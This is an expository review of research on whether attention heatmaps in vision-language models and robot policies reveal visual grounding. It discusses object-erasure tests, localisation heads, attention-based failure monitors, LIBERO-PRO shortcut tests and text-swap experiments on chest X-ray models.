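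Erasing can also reveal that a policy barely needs to see the object. X-VLA, a smaller robot policy in the study, succeeded in 94% of LIBERO-Object episodes with the requested object erased and the gap filled in, compared with 99% normally. It may have memorized where the objects stand in that suite. In the same test, π0.5 succeeded only 13% of the time and OpenVLA almost never. These two evidently need to see something where the object stands, but perhaps only to complete the grasp.

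Finally, the researchers replaced an object's name in seven of the long instructions. Changing "butter" to "milk" lowered the success rate from 100% to 90%, while changing a white mug to a red one raised it from 75% to 100%. Three other edits reduced it to 30%, including one that replaced the moka pot with a frying pan. Shi and colleagues conclude that editing the instructions has limited influence and that the policy often continues with the original task.

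The paper does not specify whether success after an edit means completing the new task or the original one. The 90% success rate after the change to "milk" shows that the robot ignored the edit if success means the original task, but that it followed the edit if success means the new one. The paper's conclusion fits the original-task reading better. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with only 20 episodes per instruction, so a drop from 100% to 90% could be a difference of just two episodes.

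If their conclusion is right, attention can follow the stages of a task while the policy often ignores changes to the instruction's wording. The shift in attention from the stove to the moka pot is therefore poor evidence that the policy understood "moka pot". Recording which object the gripper first closed on after each edit would have been more informative than the success rate.

### When two measures of the same map disagree

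Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Night VLA*, added thermal and depth cameras to a robot policy. In one task, the robot had to pick up the hot one of two water bottles that looked the same to an ordinary camera. The researchers compared the policy's maps with and without the thermal image in ten episodes:

| Measure | Without thermal image | With thermal image |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on the hot object | 16.8% | 53.5% |
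| Spread of the map (0 = a single point, 1 = even) | 0.228 | 0.052 |
| Correlation with the heat of each pixel | −0.064 | 0.081 |

These maps combine the action tokens' attention with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which image regions affect a network's output, so they don't show attention alone.

The mass more than tripled, but the correlation remained close to zero. These results are compatible because the correlation measures whether hotter pixels have higher values in the map across the entire picture. Suppose a hot bottle covers 26 of 256 patches, all equally hot, and everything else is equally cool. If the map puts all its weight on a single patch of the bottle, the mass is 1 but the correlation is only 0.19, because the other 25 hot patches receive nothing. A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out good localisation, and a paper that reported only one of these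 measures could make the same map look very good or very poor.

The measure of spread is the entropy of the map, normalised to run from 0 to 1. With the usual normalisation, a value of 0.052 means that nearly all the weight is on one or two points, so the mass on the hot bottle in a single episode would usually be close to either 0 or 1. An average mass of 53.5% would then suggest that the map put nearly all its weight on the hot bottle in about half the episodes and almost none in the rest, rather than about half its weight in every episode.

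Comparing the maps with and without the thermal image is a sensible control, and it shows that the thermal image changes where attention falls. But every episode in the comparison used an instruction to pick up the hot bottle, so a network that attended to the brightest area of a thermal image would produce the same result without connecting that area to the word "hot". Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy has learned this connection. They could have tested this by asking for the cold bottle and checking whether the map changed.

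### Finding the heads that localise

Even the best measure can miss localisation if it averages over heads that mostly do something else. *AnswerMap* asked vision-language models to point at objects, then checked whether their attention maps were high where the model pointed. The score is the probability that this place outranks a random one, so chance is 0.5. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the map from the best of 36 layers scored 0.38, and in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B it scored 0.63. The paper attributes the below-chance score to attention sinks.

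The same group that described visual attention sinks has shown that a few heads can do much better. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, examined ten vision-language models and looked for what they call localisation heads. Their procedure does not use the correct locations of the objects. It begins by discarding heads that give little attention to the image, with a cutoff of 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. It then measures how scattered each remaining map is. Patches above the map's average form one or more connected clusters, and if cluster *i* contains a share *p* of these patches, the spatial entropy is

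$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A single cluster has an entropy of 0, and two equal clusters have an entropy of 0.69. For each of 1,000 pairs of photographs and phrases, the researchers noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy. They kept the three heads that appeared most often and used them for every later photograph.

A compact cluster could lie anywhere, so the choice of heads needed a separate test against the correct locations. Kang and colleagues added up the three maps, drew a box around the brightest region and counted the box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. They also tried other ways of choosing heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B:

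| How the three heads were chosen | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| Both criteria, same heads for every photograph | 87.2% |
| Both criteria, new heads for each photograph | 67.4% |
| Low entropy only, same heads | 31.3% |
| Attention to the image only, same heads | 23.9% |

Using the same heads for every photograph helps because a head can produce a compact cluster in the wrong place by chance, but it is unlikely to keep producing compact clusters across 1,000 photographs unless it has a consistent function. In a related test that scored the object's outline, the average score over the ten models rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. Since adding two heads lowered the score that much, averaging over all the heads could easily hide the object.

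*AnswerMap* tried a version of this method on Qwen3-VL-4B that chose heads separately for each photograph, without first calibrating on a larger set. This version performed no better than noise. The average position of its maps was 0.375 of the image's diagonal from where the model pointed, about twice as far as the middle of the photograph was (0.189). Deleting the highlighted regions changed the model's answers no more often than deleting random regions.

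*AnswerMap* describes this as consistent with the earlier work, but Kang and colleagues still got 67.4% of boxes right when they chose new heads for each photograph, which is worse than with fixed heads but far better than noise. The difference between the two results may come from the newer model or from details of how *AnswerMap* adapted the method. In both papers, heads chosen from a single photograph are less reliable.

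This also helps researchers avoid picking one of π0.5's 144 heads just because it happens to highlight the butter. They can choose heads using one set of scenes and measure them on another. For a robot policy, the second set must have the objects in different places. Otherwise, a head that always attends to the butter's usual position would pass the test.

Finding a localisation head doesn't show that the model uses it. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for an object's bounding box, it was right only 2.9% of the time, while boxes drawn from the attention of three of its heads were right 82.3% of the time. Some of this gap may be due to the model's difficulty in writing coordinates. But the heads contained far more information about the object's location than the model's answers did, and the researchers suggest that these heads may support text generation only indirectly.

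## Whether attention on the right region predicts correct behaviour

If a model's output depends on what it attends to, attention should fall on the right region more often when the model succeeds than when it fails. Researchers can check this by recording attention and outcomes over many cases, without changing anything inside the model. The results seem to conflict. Models that answer questions about images often attend to the right place and still answer wrongly, but one group of researchers used attention to stop about 90% of failing robot episodes before they ran out of time.

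### Wrong answers despite attention on the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the part of each image that contains the answer. For each layer of several vision-language models, they compared attention on patches inside and outside the box, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers, the patches inside the box received much more attention than the rest of the image, whether the model answered correctly or not.

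They also used AUROC to measure how well attention separates evidence patches from other patches. AUROC here is the probability that a random evidence patch receives more attention than a random patch from elsewhere, and chance is 0.5. On 100 questions about text in photographs, AUROC averaged 0.80 across all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.89 across the best three.

So attention can fall on the evidence when the answer is wrong, but these averages don't show how often it does. If it fell on the evidence in half of the wrong answers and was scattered in the other half, the evidence would still get much more attention than the background on average. We also can't tell from these averages whether attention could predict which answers are wrong.

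To help the models use the evidence, Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention, down to half their original brightness, and asked the question again. Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The largest gain was 11.1 points, from 38.5% to 49.6%, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

That gain is weaker evidence because the highlighting wasn't based on LLaVA-NeXT's own attention. Extracting that attention took too much memory, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention instead, and did the same for the InternVL3.5 models. The result shows that LLaVA-NeXT benefits from highlighting based on a stronger model's attention, but not that its own attention was already on the evidence. The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average.

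Even this smaller gain may have other causes. The highlighted images came with a new instruction to use only words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches. With Gemma-3-4B, an older highlighting method located the evidence barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51), but it still raised a score for word overlap with the correct answer by 5.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the new method. The experiments by Shrestha and colleagues suggest that deliberately highlighting irrelevant regions would have been a useful control.

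A model may also find the evidence but answer from memory. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fifth circle to the Audi logo, and asked models mostly to count things in them. Five leading models at the time averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. They then mapped attention in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it answered a question about the altered logo, its last layer attended strongly to all five circles, but its answer was "4". In a separate test with images of animals that had an extra leg, a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the output of the models' vision encoders with 95% accuracy, so the information had at least entered the models.

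In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models describe the differences between two almost identical images. Their maps show that attention sometimes missed the changed region, and sometimes landed there even though the model described the wrong change. Both papers show selected maps rather than counts, so they establish that a model can attend to the right place and answer wrongly, but not that this is common.

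### Correlations with correct answers

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested prediction more directly. They asked three vision-language models which objects were in an image, how many there were and how they were arranged, plus some open-ended questions. Across 3,090 pooled samples, correctness correlated at 0.001 with the number of separate bright clusters in the attention map and at −0.012 with the map's entropy, or spread. The 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.035 either side, so a linear relationship strong enough to be useful is very unlikely.

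But both measures describe how attention is spread, not which object it falls on. A map with all its attention on the butter can have the same number of clusters and the same entropy as one with all its attention on an equally large basket. The correlations are therefore evidence against treating a sharp map as a reason to trust an answer, but they don't measure whether attention on the right object is associated with a correct answer.

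Pooling different kinds of questions could also hide a relationship between attention and correctness. A model should probably attend to three places to count three baseball players, but one place is enough to find a chair. For "Is this a rainy day?", attention spread over the whole picture may be best. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in 22% of correct answers, often for questions like this last one.

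In 15% of wrong answers, attention was compact and on the relevant objects. In one such case, the model attended only to a chair and answered that there was no chair. To judge whether well-placed attention predicts success, one would also need the percentage among right answers. If that were also 15%, well-placed attention would not help predict success, but if it were 60%, it would be a good sign even though it sometimes accompanied errors.

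The researchers also trained a classifier to predict correctness from 11 features of the attention maps, and it was right 52% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. This is close to chance only if the data had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, always predicting the more common outcome would do much better, because the three models answered 68%, 79% and 29% of questions correctly.

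More detailed information about attention predicted correctness better than entropy alone. A neural network that received the complete maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 18,432 numbers per answer, reached an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.504 for entropy. AUROC here is the probability that a predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed scored 0.784. For PaliGemma-3B, attention from selected heads explained up to 8% of the variation in correctness, a correlation of about 0.28.

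The maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but that information may have little to do with grounding. A network given the whole map could learn to recognise crowded pictures or counting questions, which models often get wrong, and use them to predict errors regardless of whether attention is on the right object.

### Stopping robots whose attention departs from a successful run

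In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares a robot's attention over time with that of a successful run. They tested four policies (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and UniVLA) on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. All four completed every task with the original instructions. They then reworded each instruction in 13 ways without changing its meaning or the scene, which gave 130 episodes per policy. π0.5 succeeded in 119 of them and OpenVLA in 63.

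Each time the policy computes a new movement, the monitor makes a map of gradient-weighted attention, which gives more weight to patches that influence the predicted movement. It then uses masks from the simulator to calculate each object's share of this weighted attention. Objects differ between tasks, so the monitor reduces the shares to four channels that have the same meaning in every task: the objects named in the instruction, the unnamed object with the largest share, all other unnamed objects, and the gripper.

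Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", and the bowl and plate together receive 0.36 of the attention, the stove 0.09, the remaining objects 0.04, the gripper 0.25 and the background the rest. The monitor takes the square root of each of the first four shares so that one large share does not dominate, and records 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

Comparing two runs second by second would penalise a robot for being slow. The monitor instead uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in either run to several in the other, provided that they stay in order. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the total difference between the four channels at moment *i* of the new run and moment *j* of the successful one, the lowest cost of matching the runs up to those moments is

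$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

If the successful robot attended to the bowl for two seconds and then to the plate, a second robot that attends to the bowl for four seconds before the plate is not penalised for the difference in timing. It is penalised if it attends to the stove, because stretching time cannot make the stove match the bowl or the plate.

The monitor derives two scores from these costs, each adjusted for the length of the runs. The on-track score compares the run so far with the best-matching opening part of the successful run. The completion score shows whether the whole successful sequence has appeared. A robot that stalls while attending to the bowl stays on track but never completes the sequence, so the monitor needs both scores.

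It stops the robot if either score stays unusually high for three seconds, not counting the first two seconds of the episode. Darwish and colleagues set the threshold so that it should stop about 5% of successful runs:

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes stopped | 58 of 67 | 13 of 15 | 24 of 25 | 11 of 11 |
| Successful episodes stopped | 3 of 63 | 5 of 115 | 3 of 105 | 5 of 119 |
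| Median time of stopping a failure | 10.3 s | 9.6 s | 11.5 s | 5.0 s |

The monitor thus caught 87% to 100% of failures with 3% to 5% false stops. These rates mean little without the stopping times, because a simple time limit might achieve them too. Failed episodes always run for the full 20 seconds, while successful ones end when the task is done. If 95% of successful robots finish within 15 seconds, for example, stopping every robot still running then would catch all failures with 5% false stops. The researchers don't compare their monitor with a time limit. For π0.5, however, the median stop came at five seconds, the earliest the monitor allows, and a time limit that short would probably stop many successful robots.

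They did compare it with simpler versions and with other signals, at the same 3% to 5% rate of false stops. The table gives the percentage of failures that each one caught:

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| On-track score only | 63 | 67 | 96 | 100 |
| Completion score only | 72 | 67 | 72 | 100 |
| Only the channel for named objects | 66 | 60 | 88 | 100 |
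| No time warping | 69 | 73 | 60 | 100 |
| Four channels, each moment judged separately | 57 | 53 | 44 | 55 |
| Share of attention on the named objects | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
| The robot's movements, with time warping | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Most parts of the monitor help with at least two policies. There are so few failures that one episode is worth 7 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 9 for π0.5, which makes some of the differences unreliable. The researchers set the monitor's threshold using only successful runs, but they designed the monitor using both successful and failed runs, so it might do somewhat worse on new tasks.

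### Possible explanations for the conflict

The data best support the idea that a sequence of maps is more informative than a single one. When Darwish and colleagues judged the four channels one moment at a time, detection fell to between 44% and 57%. This makes sense for a task with several stages, because attention on the plate is appropriate when the robot is about to put the bowl down but a bad sign when it should be picking the bowl up. A question about a photograph usually has no such stages, so a study of single answers can't use a sequence of maps in this way.

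A reference for the specific task probably helps as well, but the evidence is less clear. The monitor caught 40% of UniVLA's failures using only the share of attention on the named objects, and 88% when it compared how that share changed over time with a successful run. This comparison adds both a reference and the order of events, so it doesn't separate their effects. The reference was also unusually good, because the scene and starting positions were identical and only the wording differed. In the question-answering studies, every image was different, and there was no successful run on the same image to compare with. Testing the monitor with the objects in new places, or with a reference from another task, would show how much it depends on a closely matched reference.

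Nobody has tested whether gradient weighting explains the difference. Darwish and colleagues used it in all their attention signals, so they have no result for plain attention. Gradient weighting isn't sufficient, since the share of gradient-weighted attention on the named objects detected only about half of the failures for two policies. A study of robot navigation suggests that it may not be necessary either. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) monitored plain attention between the instruction and the camera images in three of a model's 1,024 heads. This method detected 44.6% of the episodes in which the robot left its path, with false alarms in 11.7% of the others. A rule that checked whether the robot had stopped moving detected 24.5%, with false alarms in 4.8%.

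Jeong and colleagues' rule raises an alarm when the entropy of attention stays above 95% of its recent average for nine steps in a row. They interpret the alarm as a sign that attention has suddenly scattered, but it also goes off if attention doesn't change at all. Longer episodes give it more chances to go off, and robots that lose their way may simply travel for longer. They also chose the attention heads and the threshold using episodes with known deviations.

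The remaining possibility, which also applies to the failed episodes in the DTP experiments, is that attention changes because the robot has already gone wrong. Unlike an answer to a question about a photograph, every movement of an arm changes the next camera image. Since action attention in π0.5 is stronger near the gripper, it may follow the arm to the plate, whatever caused the arm to move there, and the monitor will detect the shift. In one failed OpenVLA episode that Darwish and colleagues describe, attention moved from the bowl and the drawer to the plate after four seconds, and the monitor stopped the robot a second later. The shift in attention could have caused the mistake or resulted from it.

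The last row of the table, which uses the robot's movements and no attention, fits this possibility. Monitoring movements alone caught as many of π0.5's failures as the full monitor did and one more of UniVLA's, while the full monitor caught one more of OpenVLA-OFT's. Attention was clearly better only for OpenVLA, by about ten episodes out of 67. The failures were therefore usually visible in what the arm was doing. These results don't show whether attention goes wrong before the arm does, because they don't compare when each signal first departs from the successful run.

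How well attention predicts failure also depends on the kind of failure. Darwish and colleagues report that when the monitor didn't detect a failure, the robot had mostly attended to the right object but physically missed it. This is almost guaranteed, since a monitor based on attention can't detect a failure in which attention looks normal. But it matches the findings on question answering, where a model can locate the chair or the circles and then make a mistake in a later step. The monitor would probably have caught fewer of the robots' failures if a larger share had been failed grasps of the right object.

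Another test in the same paper separates the choice of object from success. OpenVLA received 87 new instructions that combined known actions and objects, and followed none of them. In 23 episodes, it still approached or handled the most relevant named object. Early in those episodes, that object had a median attention share of 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the other episodes. Attention was a fair guide to which object the robot would engage with. This is the closest the study comes to evidence about timing, but the arm may already have been heading for the object.

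### Prediction and explanation

A monitor can use attention to detect failures even if misplaced attention doesn't cause them, as long as the two reliably occur together. Suppose a reworded instruction makes a policy perform the wrong task in 40 of 100 episodes, moving the arm to the plate instead of the bowl. Attention follows the gripper, so it leaves the bowl in 38 of these episodes. It also leaves the bowl in 3 of the 60 successful episodes, for some other reason. A monitor that stops the policy when attention leaves the bowl would catch 95% of failures and wrongly stop 5% of successful episodes. In this example, moving attention back to the bowl would not change where the arm went, but the figures could be the same if misplaced attention had caused the error.

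The misunderstood wording could also cause both changes separately. An engineer needs to know which explanation is true to repair the policy, but not to stop the robot in time. The same caution applies to a correlation between success and how much a policy relies on irrelevant parts of the image.

Attention to a region can contribute to correct answers without predicting which answers are correct. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points for PaliGemma-3B, so the models needed at least some of the information in those patches. Yet the clustering and spread of attention hardly predicted which answers were right. If a model needs to see a chair to answer a question, and attends to it nearly every time, attention will be similar in right and wrong answers, and the errors will depend on later processing.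 A weak correlation between attention and accuracy is therefore no better evidence that a model doesn't use the region than a strong one is that it does.

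## Moving the object or changing the instruction

A policy that finds the butter by sight and one that has memorised its position behave the same as long as the butter stays there, and both can produce a heatmap that highlights it. If nothing in the scene has moved, running more episodes or comparing attention in successful and failed episodes can't distinguish the two policies.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's tests are nearly identical to its training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and goal are the same, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to notice.

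### Two tests and their predictions

An experimenter can test whether a policy uses what it sees or repeats what it remembers by moving the object and keeping the instruction, or by keeping the scene and naming another object. LIBERO-PRO includes both changes, called Position and Task, along with changes to the objects' appearance, the instruction's wording and the background. In the versions most relevant here, Position swaps the requested object with another one, and Task requests a different object in an unchanged scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a policy that replays its training movements fails both.

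The two tests also help to identify what a failing policy is doing instead. It may be using a scene shortcut and simply performing the familiar task. Or it may be using an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction sends the arm to the place where the named object stood in training. Suppose that the butter stood at the back left in its training task and the milk at the front right in its own. In the butter scene, the milk stands in the middle of the table. The table applies the predictions that Zhang and colleagues set out to this example:

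| Policy | Usual scene, "pick up the butter" | Position: butter swapped with the soup, "pick up the butter" | Task: usual scene, "pick up the milk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Back left | The butter's new place | Middle |
| Scene shortcut | Back left | Back left | Back left |
| Instruction shortcut | Back left | Back left | Front right |

Moving the object distinguishes a grounded policy from the two shortcut policies, but it doesn't distinguish the shortcuts from each other. Changing the instruction distinguishes all three, provided that each policy would send the arm to a different place. In LIBERO-Object, some of these places may often coincide, because every requested object has one of only two training places. If the milk had also stood at the back left in its own task, both shortcuts would send the arm there. If the milk stood at the front right in the butter scene, a policy using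 the instruction shortcut would pick it up and appear grounded. Zhang and colleagues selected scenes that avoid both coincidences.

Swapping objects can mislead in other ways. The soup now stands where the butter used to be, so an arm that goes there might have misidentified the soup as butter rather than relied on a memorized position. Leaving the old position empty rules out that error. The swap may also put the butter at the suite's other training position, which the arm could reach by repeating a movement learned for another task.

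The same two changes test whether attention tracks the object. Comparing maps from the first moment of each episode works best, because action attention tends to follow the gripper. In the Task test, the first camera image is the same under both instructions, so any difference between the maps must come from the instruction.

### What LIBERO-PRO found

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0.5 and its predecessor π0. When they moved the objects in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes and the other two models in none. When they tested increasing displacements, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and the success rate of π0.5 fell to zero at roughly 0.4 units.

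They also describe some cases in which the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing. When they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing altogether, the gripper went to the usual place and closed on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before. They conclude that the policies rely on memorised movements instead of understanding the task.

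The grasp at empty air is the strongest of these examples because it shows that the robot can make the movement without seeing the object. The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence. "xxx" has no correct response, so even a policy that follows instructions with real words, such as "milk", might fall back on the familiar task.

Most results on LIBERO-PRO are success rates, which don't show where the arm went. Xu and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% under both Position and Task, and interpret this as a collapse into visual shortcuts. But an instruction shortcut would also produce 0%, and Zhang and colleagues found that π0 uses one. A policy with good grounding can also have a low success rate. Xu and colleagues trained a policy that scored 23% on LIBERO-Goal with moved objects, below the 38% they report for π0.5. They say it mostly followed the instruction but had trouble avoiding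 obstacles.

Success rates also vary greatly between papers. For π0.5 under Task, Xu and colleagues report at most 1% in each of three suites, while Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 30% across the same three. This difference, which may come from different versions of the policy or the test, makes it risky to compare results across papers.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses a more direct measure. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps the LIBERO scenes unchanged but changes the instruction to another feasible task. It then counts how often the gripper touches the requested object, even if the robot does not finish the task. Recording which object the gripper first closes on is stricter, because a gripper can brush against one object on its way to another.

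### Editing video games to test saliency maps

None of these results involve heatmaps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) provided the template for testing a heatmap by changing the scene, using agents that play Atari video games. They first reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. All 46 treated a bright area as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only three came with further experiments, and one of those experiments only collected more maps from additional runs of the game. None of the nine claims based on attention maps had experimental support.

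Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind, using versions of the games in which they could move objects and change the score. Their agent was a convolutional network. They made its maps from gradients, or by blurring or covering part of the picture and measuring the effect on the network's output. The maps did not show attention weights, so the results provide little evidence about attention in transformers, but the method of changing the game to test a claim applies to any heatmap.

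In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap in the wall of bricks that lets the ball reach the top. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the gap. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the bright area became fainter in one direction and stronger in the other. Even when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the pattern around the tunnel did not carry over.

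So the brightness depended on where the tunnel was, not just on its being a tunnel. The experiment measured only the map, not whether the agent still sent the ball through the relocated gap. The agent may have been aiming at tunnels all along, but the map is not good evidence that it was.

Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, gave almost the opposite result. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four edits changed how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, so the score did affect its play, as the map suggested. But the score's brightness stayed much the same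 under all four edits, and changes in brightness were only weakly correlated with changes in performance (0.04 to 0.27), so the map gave almost no indication of when the agent would do badly.

The last claim Atrey and colleagues tested was that the agent watches for enemies close to it. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. They describe this as no correlation, which is too strong, because the claim predicts a negative correlation and two of the five values were close to −0.3. But when they moved the enemies nearer or farther away, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, so distance itself did not cause the link seen in ordinary play.

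A "fat-hand" intervention changes more than the experimenter intends. Moving the butter on a robot's table can be one, because the move may also make the butter harder to grasp or put it behind a bottle. A failed grasp then wouldn't show that the robot had failed to find the butter.

### Changing the text beside an X-ray

The clearest example of the other test, which keeps the image and changes the words, comes from medicine. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, Young and colleagues, 2022) examines GLoRIA, a model trained on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. For each word in a sentence, GLoRIA computes attention weights over regions of the X-ray, much like name attention in a robot policy. Averaging these weights over the words gives a heatmap for the whole sentence.

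The researchers compared these heatmaps with boxes around the parts of the body that each sentence describes. The AUROC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, so the attention seemed to fall on the right area reasonably well. They then changed the text but kept the boxes. If "left lung" becomes "right lung", attention that follows the text should move to the other side, and its overlap with the original box should fall sharply.

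Swapping "left" and "right" barely changed the score, even for sentences about only one lung, where the effect should have been largest. Replacing the sentence with a random one from another patient's report also made almost no difference. Only replacing the boxes with boxes from other X-rays clearly lowered the score. The heatmaps thus depended mainly on the image. As McInerney and colleagues note, the lungs fill most of a chest X-ray and are a good guess for almost any sentence, so a map can score well above chance without using the text.

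The boxes were often much larger than the area of interest, so attention could have shifted within a box without affecting the score. The researchers also compared the maps directly using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical maps. Replacing the text with a random sentence gave an average divergence of 0.08, which suggests that the text had a small influence on the maps. If that figure adds up the divergence in both directions, it is about the same as changing an even split between two regions to 64% and 36%.

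A radiologist also rated 50 of GLoRIA's heatmaps from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 for how much of the relevant area they covered, but only 1.8 for how much of the highlighting was relevant and 1.7 for how intuitive they were. These scores are rough because they come from one rater, but they give a much less favourable impression than an AUROC of 0.69.

Two modest changes made attention more responsive to the text in versions of the model that the researchers trained themselves. The first was further training on 30 examples with the correct regions marked, which raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.64 and the divergence under random text from 0.04 to 0.17. The second was a dummy token that could receive attention when a sentence didn't refer to any particular region. The radiologist rated the maps from this version the most intuitive. Without the token, mistaken maps often highlighted the edges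 or corners of the X-ray, perhaps because the model had to assign its attention somewhere. This resembles the attention sinks in later vision-language models.

The retrained model could connect text with images despite its poor maps. Before these changes, it picked the sentence that belonged to an X-ray over a random one 83% of the time, by comparing a single vector for the whole image with one for the whole sentence. Its failure to move attention from one lung to the other therefore does not show that it ignored the text in general.

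### Requesting another object in a familiar scene

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) changed the object requested in a robot's instruction, then examined both the movement and the network. It tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are also trained to predict future video. In each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, the researchers replaced the name of the original object with each of the five others on the table. For example, they changed "ketchup" to "milk" in an instruction to put the ketchup in the basket, while keeping the scene and the arm's starting position the same. They did the same with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on real robots, in six scenes with six objects each.

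The table shows how often each policy made a definite approach to an object or tried to handle it, and how often it completed the task with that object:

| Setting | Policy | Approached requested object | Completed with requested object | Approached original object | Completed with original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
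| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Every policy picked the requested object less often than the 17% expected from choosing one of the six objects at random. The policies usually completed the task, but with the wrong object, so poor motor control doesn't explain the failures. Training to predict video did not help.

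This looks like a scene shortcut, and it probably is one for three of the policies, but π0.5 is less certain. The researchers used every other object in the scene as a replacement. Some replacements may have had the same training place as the original, in which case an instruction shortcut would also have led to the original object. Some of the 13% might also be objects that happened to stand at their own training places. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes without such coincidences, and in those π0.5 mostly went to the requested object's training place and almost never reached the object itself. That is hard to reconcile with the 86.5%, unless the two groups used differently trained versions of π0.5 or most of the replacements shared the original's training place.

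### Whether the policies registered the new instruction

Jiang and colleagues found that the words do affect a policy that keeps picking up the original object. When they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a purple umbrella, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. The last figure is close to chance, since the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene. These results also count against what the "xxx" example seemed to suggest, that the policies ignore nonsense.

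Replacing only the nouns with random ones had much less effect on LIBERO-Object, where π0.5 still succeeded 96.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction still named the right object in half of the ten tasks. The program replaced only nouns on a list of 45, which includes "butter", "sauce" and "basket" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "dressing".

The researchers also examined how the planned movement develops inside the network. After each layer, they applied the network's final output step to the vectors of the action tokens to get a rough version of the movement predicted so far. They then measured how far each changed instruction shifted this prediction from the one for the original instruction. Random sentences shifted it most, followed by the names of other objects on the table, and then the names of objects that were not there. This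 result comes from one successful episode for each policy. It shows that the words change the prediction, but not that the prediction moves towards the requested object.

Next, they tested whether the network still contained the name of the requested object. They averaged the vectors of the instruction tokens and trained a linear classifier to identify the object from the average, using 60 scene-object combinations in simulation and 36 from the real robots. Accuracy on held-out examples was essentially perfect for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

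The classifier's success is unsurprising, because the vectors come from the words of the instruction, and one of those words is the object's name. Brunner and colleagues could recover the original words even from BERT's last layer. The classifier could succeed even if the network had never connected the word "milk" with the milk on the table. Jiang and colleagues say that the test does not establish visual grounding or show that the network uses the information. A classifier that could predict the milk's location from the action tokens would be much stronger evidence of grounding.

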